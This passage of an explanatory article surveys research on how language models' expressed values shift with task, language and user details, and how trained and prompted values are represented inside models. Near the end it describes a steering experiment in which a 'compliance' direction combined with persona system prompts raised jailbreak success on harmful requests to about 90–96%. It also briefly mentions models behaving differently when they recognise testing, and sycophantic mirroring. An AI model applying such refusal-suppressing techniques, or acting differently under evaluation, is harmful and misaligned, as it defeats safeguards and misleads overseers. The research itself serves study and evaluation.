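Some explanations for the mirroring are less worrying. A user who mentions transparency may be drafting a policy on it, which would give Claude good reason to write about it too. The labelling model also processed both sides of each conversation, so a user's mention of transparency could have made it more likely to label the reply with that value. Huang and colleagues leave open whether the mirroring was appropriate or sycophantic.

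Users who invoked creative freedom were unusually likely to get strong support from Claude and also unusually likely to meet resistance. The researchers suggest that the response depended on what users wanted the freedom for, such as violent content or a more fulfilling career. If so, Claude was responding to the user's purpose, which is a relevant cue, and not just to the name of the value.

### Support and resistance

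A separate set of labels recorded how Claude treated the values that users expressed or strongly implied. Users in 35.7% of the conversations showed no clear values, so the second column below gives each response as a share of the remaining 64.3%.

| Claude's response to the user's values | All subjective conversations | Conversations where the user showed values |
|---|---|---|
| Strong support | 28.2% | 43.9% |
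| Mild support | 14.5% | 22.6% |
| Neutral acknowledgement | 9.6% | 14.9% |
| Reframing | 6.6% | 10.3% |
| Mild resistance | 2.4% | 3.7% |
| Strong resistance | 3.0% | 4.7% |

Reframing means accepting a user's concern but offering another way to see it. Claude did this most in conversations about mental health and relationships. Claude most often resisted strongly when users tried to get harmful, explicit or unethical content, and it typically expressed values such as ethical boundaries in response.

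Claude also stated its values openly more often when it resisted or reframed. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Values in the wild*, suggests that strong resistance might show Claude's "deepest, most immovable values". The argument is that Claude's training pushes it to be helpful, so a value that makes it refuse must have outweighed a strong competing aim. That would be evidence of how strong the value is when it is active.

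But these values may only have been easier to see. People expect a reason for a refusal, but not for help with a cover letter. Concern about harm could have influenced both responses and been visible only in the refusal. The list of openly stated values is also skewed, because the instructions for compiling it excluded ordinary politeness and professionalism unless Claude emphasised them. This partly explains why intellectual honesty and harm prevention ranked high on the list.

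Another problem is that the resistance category contains only the cases where Claude resisted. Suppose 100 people ask for malicious software, and Claude refuses 60 and helps 40. The 60 refusals would look just as principled as if Claude had refused all 100, while the 40 failures would count as some other kind of response. The study did find rare labels such as "amorality" and "dominance", which Anthropic thinks probably came from jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). To judge how strongly Claude values harm prevention, researchers would need to know how many harmful requests it received and what share it refused.

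Anthropic later used the 3,307 values to write scenarios for a more direct test, in which twelve leading models had to trade one value off against another.

### The consistency that developers want

Developers want some of a model's behavior to vary with context. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character the company hopes to give Claude, allows Claude's tone to change, so it can be more playful in casual chat and more precise in technical discussion. The document also calls for Claude's character and values to "remain fundamentally stable" across creative writing, philosophy, technical problems and emotional conversations. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's outputs might not always match the document's description.

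OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. According to *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), it covers both ChatGPT and the service through which other companies use OpenAI's models. It sets default behaviour in areas including honesty, personality and style.

A change of tone can be hard to tell from a change of values. A reviewer who phrases her criticism gently has changed only her tone, unless she also leaves out the worst of it and so puts kindness above honesty.

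### Differences between models and languages

Comparing models in ordinary use is difficult because people use different models for different tasks. In the 2025 study, Claude 3 Opus strongly resisted users in 9.5% of subjective conversations, compared with 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Within creative writing, however, the rate was slightly lower for Opus (7.9%) than for the main sample (9.4%), which was mostly 3.5 Sonnet. Much of the overall gap may therefore have come from differences in what people used the two models for.

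A follow-up study published in July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, adjusted for such differences. The researchers sampled 309,815 subjective conversations, split evenly between three newer models and the 20 commonest languages on Claude.ai. They merged the 3,307 values into 339, and a Claude model marked each of these as present or absent in every conversation. A statistical method then looked for values that tended to occur together and combined them into four scales:

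- deference (accommodating the user) against caution (guarding against harm)
- warmth against rigour
- depth against brevity
- candour (being open about uncertainty) against execution (giving a polished, confident answer)

According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, the four scales captured about 15% of the variation that remained after the researchers adjusted for each conversation's task, topic and user values. The other 85% includes labelling errors and every pattern that the scales miss. Since a few dozen values dominate each scale, a model could keep the same position on all four while a rare protective value, such as child safety, became much weaker.

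The models' average positions differed modestly. Opus 4.7 was 0.24 standard deviations towards caution and 0.23 towards depth. Sonnet 4.6 was 0.17 towards warmth and 0.14 towards both deference and brevity. Opus 4.6 was 0.10 towards rigour, 0.09 towards deference and 0.08 towards brevity.

The widest of these gaps is between Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, which differ by 0.38 standard deviations on the scale from deference to caution. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a randomly chosen Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the models did not differ. The choice among the three models accounts for only about 3% of the variation on this scale, and the rest is variation among conversations with the same model.

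Claude's warmth and rigour varied most between languages. It was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, where it joked more and praised people's ideas, and most rigorous in English and Russian, where it was more likely to challenge assumptions and ask for evidence. Its caution and depth varied less, though it was most cautious in English and most deferential in Arabic.

Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of how good it is. The language of the request has no bearing on the plan's faults, but it may be a fair reason to phrase criticism differently, because norms of politeness vary. The scales cannot show whether the Hindi speaker received the same criticism in kinder words or less criticism. Anthropic does not know how much of the variation is desirable, and suggests that uneven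 training data may have caused some of it.

In both studies, Anthropic researched its own models and used Claude models for the labelling. The Decoder reports that the labelling model in the 2026 study was Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models under study. The researchers tested it on 800 conversations translated into eight languages but could not rule out that it judged some languages differently. They also say that the results match how staff and users describe the models. The Decoder argues that this match is not an independent check, because Anthropic had already described its models in much the same way.

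### Why a value might be absent

Most of the situational values in the 2025 study appeared in response to relevant cues, such as a disputed historical event. A value may be missing from a workout plan simply because it wasn't relevant to that task.

Real conversations rarely show whether a model has a context-activated value or a more brittle one. Suppose one model refuses to help with any computer break-in, and another refuses only when the request contains the word "hack". If nearly everyone who wants such help uses the word, a week of conversations with either model would look much the same. The models would respond differently only when someone avoided the word, for example by describing the break-in as routine maintenance.

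Statistical adjustment does not solve this problem. It can account for the task, topic and user values that the labels record, but not for what they leave out, such as the user's exact wording. Neither study reported when in a conversation a value appeared, so they provide no evidence about whether values persist.

Neither study showed how Claude would have answered the same request with the cue removed. The replies were to different requests from different users, such as a question about a disputed massacre and a request for a workout plan.

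## Experiments that change the task around a value choice

Researchers can test whether a cue changes the values a model expresses by asking it the same question many times and changing only the task around the question. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues did this in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), using five models and more than 1.2 million choices between pairs of options. The models kept roughly the same order of priorities whatever they were writing, but how much they valued one outcome relative to another changed considerably.

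Each question appeared in five versions. Four of them began by giving the model a task, such as "You are writing a reddit post", and instructed it after the two options to reason within that task before choosing. The tasks were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a vlog script. The fifth version, called neutral, contained only the question. The model could write up to 768 tokens of reasoning before answering. Every pair of options appeared in both orders because models can favour whichever comes first.

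Earlier studies had found that models express different values when prompted to play a particular person. Trhlik and colleagues wanted to know whether an ordinary change of task has a similar effect, so their prompts never told the model to be someone else. The vlog is a partial exception, because its script is written in the first person for the user to speak.

### Country rankings

In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits. Four were subjective: better vibes, more beautiful people, cooler people and a more interesting culture. The other two, democracy and life expectancy, have published measures. An earlier audit of GPT-4o-mini used questions like these and concluded that the model had a built-in bias towards the Global North (broadly, the richer countries).

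Five models, six traits and ten pairs of tasks give 300 comparisons. The country preferences differed significantly between the two tasks in 37% of these, whereas chance alone would produce about 5%. The share was 40% for the four subjective traits and 31% for the other two.

The smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, had the fewest significant shifts (15 of 60), and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the most (33 of 60). Claude's answers were also steadier. In the neutral version, it chose the same country in both orders about 92% of the time, compared with 79% for Llama-3.1-8B. A small change is easier to detect in steady answers than in noisy ones, so we can't conclude from these counts that more capable models are more sensitive to context.

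The bias towards the Global North also depended on the task. On subjective traits, the average gap in rank between northern and southern countries changed by 1.9 places from one task to another. In Llama-3.3-70B, northern countries ranked an average of 2.7 places higher than southern ones in the neutral version but only 0.7 places higher in a vlog script. All five models favoured northern countries more than their own average in the neutral version and less in the vlog. An audit that uses only the neutral version therefore measures this bias near the top of each model's range.

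Trhlik and colleagues tested whether smaller changes would have had the same effect. They repeated the experiment on Llama-3.3-70B with reworded instructions, and again at different settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's word choice is. Rewording significantly changed the preferences in 3 of 30 comparisons (10%), and changing the temperature did so in 8 of 150 (5%). Changing the task did so in 22 of 60 (37%).

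The rewording was light, such as changing "You are writing a reddit post" to "You are composing a reddit post", so this control shows only that a new task matters more than a synonym. Extra text changed the moral choices of small models in the experiments by Shaw and colleagues, but it cannot explain a difference between two tasks whose instructions are about equally long. The written reasoning did not create the effect either. When Llama-3.3-70B had to choose without reasoning first, 41 of 60 comparisons were significant, compared with 22 when it reasoned, although the gap between north and south moved less.

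### How choices become utilities

The second experiment measured utilities, which are numbers for how much an agent values each outcome. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had already estimated utilities for 23 models by asking them to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". Both teams used a method that goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It assumes that the utility of an outcome varies from one choice to the next around an average μ, with a spread σ. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

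*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ(*x*)² + σ(*y*)²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value.

Suppose that a cure for a disease has an average utility of 2 for a model, a gift of $10,000 has an average utility of 1, and both have a spread of 1. The difference of 1 divided by √2 is 0.71, so the model chooses the cure 76% of the time. In practice, the researchers find the averages and spreads that best fit the observed choices.

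Choices reveal only differences between utilities, so adding 5 to every outcome's utility would fit the choices equally well. Trhlik and colleagues therefore gave the outcome "no change" a utility of zero in every task. The exchange rate between two outcomes is the ratio of their utilities, which is 2 in this example. Suppose the same model is writing a Reddit post, and the two utilities are 2.4 and 0.8. It still prefers the cure, choosing it 87% of the time, but the exchange rate has risen 1.5-fold, to 3.

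Mazeika and colleagues argued that utilities like these reveal real value systems. Larger models' choices fitted the method better, and the largest models' preferences were circular (*x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*) less than 1% of the time. Some of the values were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices, for example, implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. According to Trhlik and colleagues, the choices stayed coherent when the questions were translated into seven languages and when unrelated text came before them. Nobody had yet checked whether they stayed coherent when the task changed.

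### How far the exchange rates moved

Trhlik and colleagues used 50 outcomes of the same kind, including deaths averted in seven world regions, sums of money gained or owed, animals saved, an AI system gaining computing power, and nuclear war. For every pair of outcomes, they divided the largest of the five exchange rates by the smallest. The median ratio, averaged over the models, was 2.47. For a typical pair, then, one outcome could be worth twice as much as the other in one task and about five times as much in another.

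| Model | Country comparisons that shifted (of 60) | Median shift in exchange rates |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 | 1.69-fold |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 22 | 2.15-fold |
| Qwen3-30B | 21 | 2.33-fold |
| Mistral Small 4 | 20 | 2.49-fold |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 3.68-fold |

The amount of money that a model treated as equal to a human life shifted 1.89-fold at the median.

The 2.47-fold figure probably overstates the effect of the task. It is the ratio of the highest to the lowest of five estimates, so random error in the estimates tends to inflate it. The average shift between two tasks was 1.55-fold. The researchers ran the rewording and temperature controls only on the country rankings, so it is unclear how far the exchange rates would have moved if the task had stayed the same. When Qwen had to answer without reasoning first, its median shift fell from at least 2.33-fold to 1.36-fold.

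Ratios are also unstable when the denominator is near zero. If the utility of saving 100 bees falls from 0.1 to 0.02, the model's preferences have hardly changed, but every exchange rate with bees in the denominator becomes five times as large. This probably explains much of the extreme tail, where one pair in twenty shifted by 38-fold or more on average. Claude's figure may also be uncertain because, when a model chooses *x* over *y* every time, many different large gaps in utility fit the data about equally well.

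An exchange rate of 3 also does not mean that a model would give up three of one thing for one of the other. Mazeika and colleagues found that utility rises with the logarithm of the number of lives, so each extra life adds less than the one before. They accounted for this in their ten-for-one rate. Trhlik and colleagues report simpler ratios, which cannot be compared directly with that rate.

### What held steady

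The broad order of the 50 outcomes hardly depended on the task. The average correlation between the rankings from two tasks was 0.96, where 1 would mean an identical order. Saving lives came above receiving money, which came above owing it, and nuclear war and mass extinction stayed near the bottom. But a list with such extreme outcomes will produce a high correlation even if the middle changes order, as it did here. About 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. The average move was 2.5 places.

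Significant changes were most common for animals (34% of comparisons) and human lives (24%), and least common for world events (7%). For six of the seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked stopping an AI system from copying and modifying itself above averting one death there when writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a vlog script and for none in the other three versions.

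The earlier claim still holds in part. Within one task, a model's choices can be coherent enough to fit a single set of utilities, as Mazeika and colleagues found, but those utilities depend partly on the task. Mazeika and colleagues used the bare question, which is also a context. The models' reasoning was more hedged there than in any of the four writing tasks, and in the utility experiment the neutral rankings differed from the rest more than any other rankings except Reddit's.

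### When a shift is a failure

Some of the shifts may be appropriate. A journalist has to defend a judgement to a wide readership, while a vlogger can be personal and playful, so a model might reasonably name different countries when it writes about good vibes in the two formats. But the format should not change what it writes about life expectancy or the exchange rate it uses between lives. If a charity asks a model where its money would do the most good, the answer should be the same in a school essay and a video script.

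In questions like these, the format is an incidental cue that affects a value's strength when active. The model considers human life in every format but gives it more weight against money in some than in others. The priming studies failed to show a comparable effect of incidental cues on people. The comparison is loose, though, because an instruction to write a Reddit post is explicit and gives the model a good reason to change its style.

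A change in the order of the seven regions isn't necessarily a failure. A model with impartial values would treat a death in Europe and a death in South Asia as equally bad, so the regions would be tied and small random differences would change their order from task to task. Near-ties may explain why the correlation between Qwen's rankings of the human-life outcomes was only 0.42 in its two least similar tasks. They can't explain everything, because 24% of the comparisons involving human life were significant after a correction for multiple tests.

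It is also unclear whose preferences the answers express. A model that writes a Reddit post may be predicting what a Reddit user would say. In that task, Claude was unusually favourable to owing money and to a crash in the American housing market, but it might have been imitating Reddit users more than expressing its own priorities. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the task changes a model's preferences or only its guess about what the user expects. Readers of the finished post get the same text either way, but the difference matters more for an AI agent that takes actions during a writing task, because it could write in a character's voice and still act on its own values.

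The effects seem smaller in ordinary writing. The same team had nine models write 2,500 texts each on topics such as law and sport, in the same five formats, and used software to score each text for emotions and personality traits. The typical score was within 0.3 percentage points of that of a reference text on the same topic. The software may be insensitive, but the results suggest that a task can noticeably change a model's forced choices between lives and money without much changing the apparent personality of its writing.

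### A distribution around a trained core

A model whose answers vary this much could still have a stable average. Zhang and colleagues, who reported both "swing" and "rigidity" in their study of 106 models, explain the combination by treating a model's values as a distribution instead of a single point. Training fixes the centre, and individual answers vary around it. They write this as

*v* = *C*(*P*, *E*)

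where *v* is the value the model expresses, *P* (the prior) is what its weights contribute, *E* (the environment) is the prompt, and *C* (cognition) is the step-by-step reasoning that combines them.

To measure the effect of the environment, they described a person's situation to the models and then asked a survey question about values. The descriptions varied economic conditions, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy, at five levels of pressure. Power, stimulation and hedonism changed most. Universalism (concern for all people and for nature) and benevolence (concern for the people close to one) hardly changed. Step-by-step reasoning made the models 10% to 14% less sensitive to three of the four kinds of pressure but 13% more sensitive to risk to the community.

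This is encouraging, since the two values that resisted pressure are the closest to what developers want. But the prompts described a person, so the models may have been answering as that person would. For two smaller models, the researchers also class benevolence among the values that a prompt alone can redirect, so the resistance has limits.

The result is compatible with the unstable exchange rates, because a survey question measures how strongly a model endorses a value, while a forced choice measures how much weight the model gives that value against something else. A model could agree in every situation that all people matter and still weigh a life very differently from one situation to the next.

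The idea of a tight core rests partly on an odd comparison between one model's repeated answers and the answers of thousands of different people. In 11 of 21 representative models, the answers varied less than those of any national group in a survey of about 95,000 people. But one person's answers would presumably also vary less than a nation's if that person took the survey many times.

### Irrelevant facts about the user

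Many chat services store facts about their users and add them to later prompts, so a prompt may contain a cue the user doesn't know about. In *DRIFTLENS*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such facts change the values in a model's written reasoning when the facts are irrelevant to the question. They chose 422 questions that require a judgement, such as how to handle a conflict at work, and three reviewers agreed that the answer should not depend on who was asking. Before each question they added a fact from one of ten categories, including age, occupation and disability.

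A language model labelled each step of the reasoning with one of 11 kinds of value, in four broad groups: social, practical, protective and personal. The researchers then scored how much the sequence of labels differed from the one for the same question without the added fact. Half of the score is the share of steps that have to change to turn one sequence into the other. For example, if "protective, practical, practical" becomes "protective, personal, practical", one step in three has changed, which counts as 0.33. The other half comes from the difference in the overall mix of values.

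A model's reasoning varies between attempts at the same prompt, so the comparison needs a baseline. Meaningless additions such as filler words and extra spaces did not raise the score significantly above that baseline. Disclosures of major life events, such as a bereavement, raised it by 51% in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 18% in Qwen3-4B. The irrelevant facts had effects between these two, and the effects were significant for all ten categories in all four models. Effect sizes (*d*) were 0.75 to 0.98 in Qwen3-4B, 0.77 to 0.90 in Claude, and 0.35 to 0.49 in the other two. Being transgender and having a disability were usually among the facts with the largest effects.

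The answers often remained plausible, so a user would have little chance of noticing a problem. Human reviewers still rated them as less helpful and more distracted. Suppose a model usually analyses the legal risks of a workplace dispute, but concentrates on a user's feelings when it knows she is disabled. Each answer could look sensible on its own, and only a comparison would show that she had received less legal advice.

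Filler words have no meaning, so comparing them with "I am 70 years old" cannot show whether facts about the user have a special influence or whether any meaningful sentence would do the same. A sentence about a museum's opening hours would have been a useful third control. Written reasoning may also be an incomplete record of how a model reached its answer.

Fang and colleagues reduced the shifts with further training, but the side effects on helpfulness and other abilities varied between models and methods.

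### Value trade-offs and what they predict

In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used the list of 3,307 values from real Claude conversations to generate more than 300,000 requests in which two of the values conflict. In one, an internet company asks whether to charge poor rural communities less than wealthy cities, which sets social equity against business effectiveness. Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for the lower price, while GPT-4.1 stressed profitability. Other AI models scored each answer from 0 (strongly against the value) to 6 (strongly in favour).

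In more than 220,000 of the scenarios, at least two of the twelve models differed meaningfully, and in over 70,000, some models favoured a value that others opposed. Claude models tended to prioritise ethical responsibility, OpenAI's models tended to prioritise efficiency, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok tended to prioritise emotional connection. All the models refused more often when a request raised a risk of child grooming. These models are now old, and the test was tilted towards Claude, which supplied the list of values and most of the judges.

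Part of the disagreement may come from the developers' written guidelines. In the scenarios where models disagreed most, all five OpenAI models tested broke OpenAI's Model Spec between 5 and 13 times as often as in other scenarios. Two of the spec's principles often conflicted, such as assuming good intentions and preventing harm. If the guidelines don't settle which value takes priority, training may not settle it either, and the model's choice can then depend on details of the request.

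A test like this is most useful if it predicts what models do elsewhere. In an Alignment Forum post, a researcher who signs as Tim ranked each model's values using 43,960 of the questions. He used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each value a strength, much like a chess rating, and uses the gap between two strengths to calculate the odds that one value beats the other. The rankings predicted choices he had held back with 88.1% accuracy for Grok-4 and 85.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 62.4% for o4-mini, compared with 50% for guessing.

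The size of the gap between two values matters as well as their order. Grok-4 and GPT-4.1-mini both ranked "dramatic craft" above "narrative restraint", with gaps of 7.10 and 1.73. For an evenly worded question, those gaps correspond to choosing drama 99.9% and 85% of the time. Tim then had an automated auditor hold longer conversations with four models to see whether they made the same trade-offs. They generally did so more often than chance, and GPT-4.1-mini, with its smaller gaps, did so least often. He used only 20 pairs of values, and he had picked the four models partly because their rankings already predicted held-out choices well.

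The rankings mostly did not predict refusals. Tim rewrote borderline requests so that they mentioned a value the model ranked highly, and overall the models refused just as often. He suggests that training has given models something like firm rules, which override their other values. That would be reassuring, but the test was weak. Grok-4 ranked academic excellence highly, so in one rewritten request a user who wants reasons why women are terrible drivers also boasts about a calculus exam, which gives the model no reason to comply.

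Tim also points out that the Bradley–Terry method assumes that preferences do not depend on context. The experiments by Trhlik and colleagues give good reason to doubt this. All such measurements are also limited because models are increasingly able to recognise when they are being tested, and the values they express in a test may differ from those they act on in use.

Even a coherent ranking of outcomes may have little influence on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) estimated seven models' utilities, which predicted held-out choices with 94% accuracy on average. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and to translate from Chinese, for an imaginary competition. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of the model's ranking. Judges who could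 not see the prize preferred the work done for a high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, not significantly different from 50%.

The models could do better work when the prompt gave them a direct reason to. When the prompt included an appeal to try hard, their work won 76.8% of comparisons against their work on the same prompt without it. Zhou and Ackerman mention more mixed results from Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences matched their refusals and their advice on donations but had little or no consistent effect on how well they did a task.

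Models wrote worse entries when the prize would fund something harmful. Excluding refusals, these entries won only 40.5% of comparisons against entries with no cause attached. Zhou and Ackerman had chosen harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. Harm is a relevant cue, and it affected the quality of the writing even though the models' own rankings of countries, religions, animals and policies did not.

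## Measurements of trained and prompted values inside models

A model may be honest because of its training or because the system prompt tells it to be, and it can write the same answer in both cases. If both kinds of honesty depend on the same internal processes, the instruction activates a value that training put there. If they don't, prompted honesty could fail in situations where trained honesty wouldn't. Jongwook Han and three colleagues at Seoul National University compared trained and prompted values inside seven open models. Their paper, *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, reports that the two overlap considerably, but that each also has a part the other lacks.

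They studied the ten values in a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which include benevolence, power, achievement, security and tradition, but not honesty.

### How the researchers found a value's direction

The researchers began with 26,334 opening messages from real chatbot users, all with some bearing on these values. Each model answered with an empty system prompt and also with one that assigned it a value. For example, a prompt might tell the model that it values stimulation, defined as excitement, novelty and challenge in life. The team used 500 versions of these prompts so that the results would not depend on one wording.

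Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then labelled whether each answer expressed the value. When a user asked how to increase his salary, advice to negotiate and seek promotions counted as expressing the value of achievement. Advice to stop tying self-worth to productivity, in reply to a different question, did not. The labels agreed with those of human reviewers 91.5% of the time on a sample of 300 answers.

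At each layer, the researchers averaged the numbers in the model's activations over every token of an answer, and then compared the two groups of answers:

*v* = (average activation when the value is expressed) − (average activation when it is not)

This is the difference-in-means method, and *v* is a value vector. Each value has a trained vector, from the answers without a value prompt, and a prompted vector, from the answers with one. In Qwen2.5-7B each vector contains 3,584 numbers, but an invented example with two numbers shows the calculation:

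| | Value expressed | Value not expressed | Value vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| No value prompt | (5, 3) | (3, 2) | (2, 1) |
| Value prompt | (6, 8) | (4, 4) | (2, 4) |

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way. It is 1 if they have the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Here it is

(2 × 2 + 1 × 4) / (√5 × √20) = 8 / 10 = 0.8

Each vector may capture more than the value. The answers about salary and self-worth responded to different questions, so the trained vector could partly reflect the topic. *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, by Jin, Li and colleagues, proposes a context-controlled way to find value vectors to avoid this kind of bias. The prompted vector probably includes some of the difference between following an instruction and ignoring it, because an answer that doesn't express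 the assigned value has also failed to follow the system prompt.

### Separating the two mechanisms

To find what is particular to the prompted vector, the researchers subtracted its overlap with the trained one:

prompted-only = *p* − ((*p* · *t*) / (*t* · *t*)) *t*

*p* is the prompted vector, *t* is the trained vector, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. In the example, the formula gives a prompted-only part of (2, 4) − (8/5) × (2, 1) = (−1.2, 2.4), which is at right angles to the trained vector. Swapping the two vectors in the formula gives a trained-only part of (1.2, −0.6). Each part is 40% shorter than the vector it came from.

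The paper shows the real similarities as heat maps and says only that they are positive in every layer. It reports that subtracting the overlap removed 32% to 73% of the prompted vectors' length. If this means that the vectors became that much shorter, the cosine similarities were between about 0.73 and 0.96. If it means that the removed piece was 32% to 73% as long as the original vector, they were between 0.32 and 0.73. Both ranges are far above the similarity of two random directions in 3,584 dimensions, which would rarely exceed 0.05. But activations in real models tend to vary along a few main directions, so even unrelated vectors can be more similar than random ones.

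A vector describes how the activation changes but not which parts of the model change it, so the researchers also examined neurons, small units within each layer. Each neuron pushes the activation along one fixed line, by an amount that depends on the text. The researchers kept the 15% of neurons whose push had the largest component in the plane containing the two value vectors. They drew a shared axis in this plane, along the direction that best fits both vectors, and a second axis at right angles to it. The two ends of the second axis are the trained-only and prompted-only directions. They assigned a neuron to a group if its push was within 30 degrees of that group's direction.

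In Qwen2.5-7B, shared neurons outnumbered each of the other groups at every cutoff the team tried. The three groups cover equally wide angles, so this is reasonable evidence that the mechanisms overlap. The boundaries are less neutral, however, because the shared axis lies closer to the longer of the two vectors. In the example, the axis is 6 degrees from the prompted vector and 31 degrees from the trained one. A neuron that pushed exactly along the prompted vector would count as shared, while one that pushed exactly along the trained vector would belong to no group.

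### Steering with each vector

A vector could track a value without influencing what the model writes. To test for influence, the researchers added a multiple of each vector to the model's activations while it wrote, which is called steering. They chose the largest multiple that cost the model less than five points on a test of general knowledge. The model then answered a standard values questionnaire, by choosing from a six-point scale and also in its own words, which GPT-4o scored from 0 to 10. These are the average changes for Qwen2.5-7B across ten values and five languages:

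| Vector added | Six-point scale | Free-form answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Trained-only part | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted-only part | +1.62 | +0.52 |

On the six-point scale, the prompted-only part kept nearly three-quarters of the full vector's effect, while the trained-only part kept about a quarter. In free-form answers, which are closer to ordinary use, each part kept about half, so the contrast almost disappeared. Llama-3.1-8B did show a contrast there (+0.35 for prompted-only and +0.03 for trained-only), so the result seems to depend on the model as well as the format.

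The prompted vector also had the larger average effect on the questionnaire in four further models, including one with 32 billion parameters. The gap was 0.91 points in Gemma2-9B (+1.81 against +0.90) but only 0.08 points in Qwen3-14B, where the trained vector had the larger effect in three of the five languages. Differences in vector length may explain some of these gaps. A longer vector moves the activation further, and the researchers added the same multiple of each vector without making the vectors equally long.

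The team also had GPT-4o write 3,000 dilemmas in which values conflict, and kept 2,973 after checking them by hand. In one, a team leader must decide whether to ask an employee with problems at home to work extra hours before a deadline. Without steering, the model suggested a private conversation and flexible hours. With the trained benevolence vector, it said outright that the leader should not ask the employee to work the extra hours. Both trained and prompted vectors made answers express the target value more, and the prompted vectors had a slightly larger effect. Values that a model already expressed strongly had less room to increase, so a small effect doesn't mean a value is weak.

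Vectors calculated from English answers also worked in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean. In Qwen2.5-7B, the effect on the six-point scale was larger in Spanish than in English. This suggests the vectors capture something more general than English vocabulary. But in the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the trained vector raised scores in English and lowered them in the other four languages.

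Steering also changed behaviour in MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games that record unethical choices. The prompted power vector increased power-seeking by 11.3%, and the trained one increased it by 6.6%. The trained benevolence vector had a larger effect than the prompted one, reducing ethical violations by 9.8% compared with 7.5%.

### Situations and keywords

To find out what individual neurons respond to, the researchers ran 50,000 excerpts of web text through each model. GPT-4o-mini then described the common features of the excerpts that most strongly activated a neuron. In Qwen2.5-7B, one trained-only neuron for achievement responded to personal projects and overcoming setbacks, and one for tradition to community events and festivals. Prompted-only neurons responded more to words that name or define a value, such as "heritage" and "legacy" for tradition, or "warning" and "threat"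 for security.

If this pattern is general, the trained-only parts respond to relevant cues, such as a setback, which gives a person a reason to think about achievement even if nobody uses the word. The prompted-only parts would depend more on specific words, which are often incidental. This could help explain why a model might be honest mainly when the prompt mentions honesty.

The evidence for the pattern is thin, though. Only 5% to 9% of the selected neurons in Qwen2.5-7B were identifiably connected to values. In all three groups, many of the neurons listed for Llama-3.1-8B responded to common words such as "the" and "of". So the clear examples may not be typical.

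The difference in vocabulary is easier to see in what the models wrote. The researchers measured variety as the share of three-word sequences that were unique. This share was 65% with the trained vectors and 62% with the prompted ones, but 71% with the trained-only part and 34% with the prompted-only part. Models steered towards achievement with the prompted-only part kept repeating words such as "achieve", "excellence" and "goal".

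The researchers conclude that the trained-only part promotes variety. But they compared the vectors only with one another, not with unsteered answers, so the prompted-only part may instead have made the answers more repetitive. The answers also differed much less in meaning than in wording. On a measure of spread in meaning, the trained-only part scored 0.568 and the prompted-only part 0.555.

### Obedience to the prompt

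Subtracting the trained vector from the prompted one shows what the prompt changes. In the two-number example, the result is (0, 3), so the prompt affects only the second number. If this happened for every prompted value, the second number would probably track something common to all prompted answers.

The real models came fairly close to this. The differences for the ten values had an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.476, and a single average direction accounted for 48% to 68% of their variation. The researchers think this direction represents compliance with instructions.

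A comparison with another team's altruism vector, which was found using prompts describing a persona, supports the same conclusion. The trained vector for power had almost no similarity to the altruism vector (0.03), but the prompted vector for power had a similarity of 0.23. Power and altruism have little in common as values, so the extra similarity probably comes from the use of prompts to find both vectors.

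To test the compliance explanation, the researchers gave models harmful requests along with system prompts telling them to play a character who would help, such as a criminal programmer. They tried nine such prompts and counted an attack as successful if any of them worked. On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, the prompts alone succeeded 13.3% of the time against Llama-3.1-8B. Adding the common direction as well raised the rate to 96.0%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate rose from 27.0% to 89.0%. The direction had this effect even though it came from prompts about values such as tradition and security.

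Instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow instructions, cannot be the only source of this effect. A version of Qwen2.5-7B without that training complied with 89% of the harmful requests before steering, and subtracting the direction reduced that rate by up to 33 percentage points.

Tests with harmless instructions gave much weaker results. When the prompt specified the gender of a person in a sentence to translate, steering raised accuracy from 40% to 45% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 46% to 52% in Llama-3.1-8B. On instructions about format, length and keywords, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 28.5% to 30.4%, but the success rate in the other two models fell by about half. The researchers suggest that the direction affects how models use their existing abilities and cannot add new ones. That would explain a lack of improvement but not such a large decline, which may have happened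 because strong steering damaged the models' writing.

The direction might therefore represent adopting an assigned role, which is narrower than obedience. The value prompts and the jailbreak prompts both described a person for the model to be, whereas an instruction about format does not ask for a change of character. This explanation would fit all these results at least as well. The direction may be related to the one that other researchers have found to track a model's usual assistant persona. It could also work partly by suppressing refusals, which would have a large effect on responses to harmful requests but almost none on translation.

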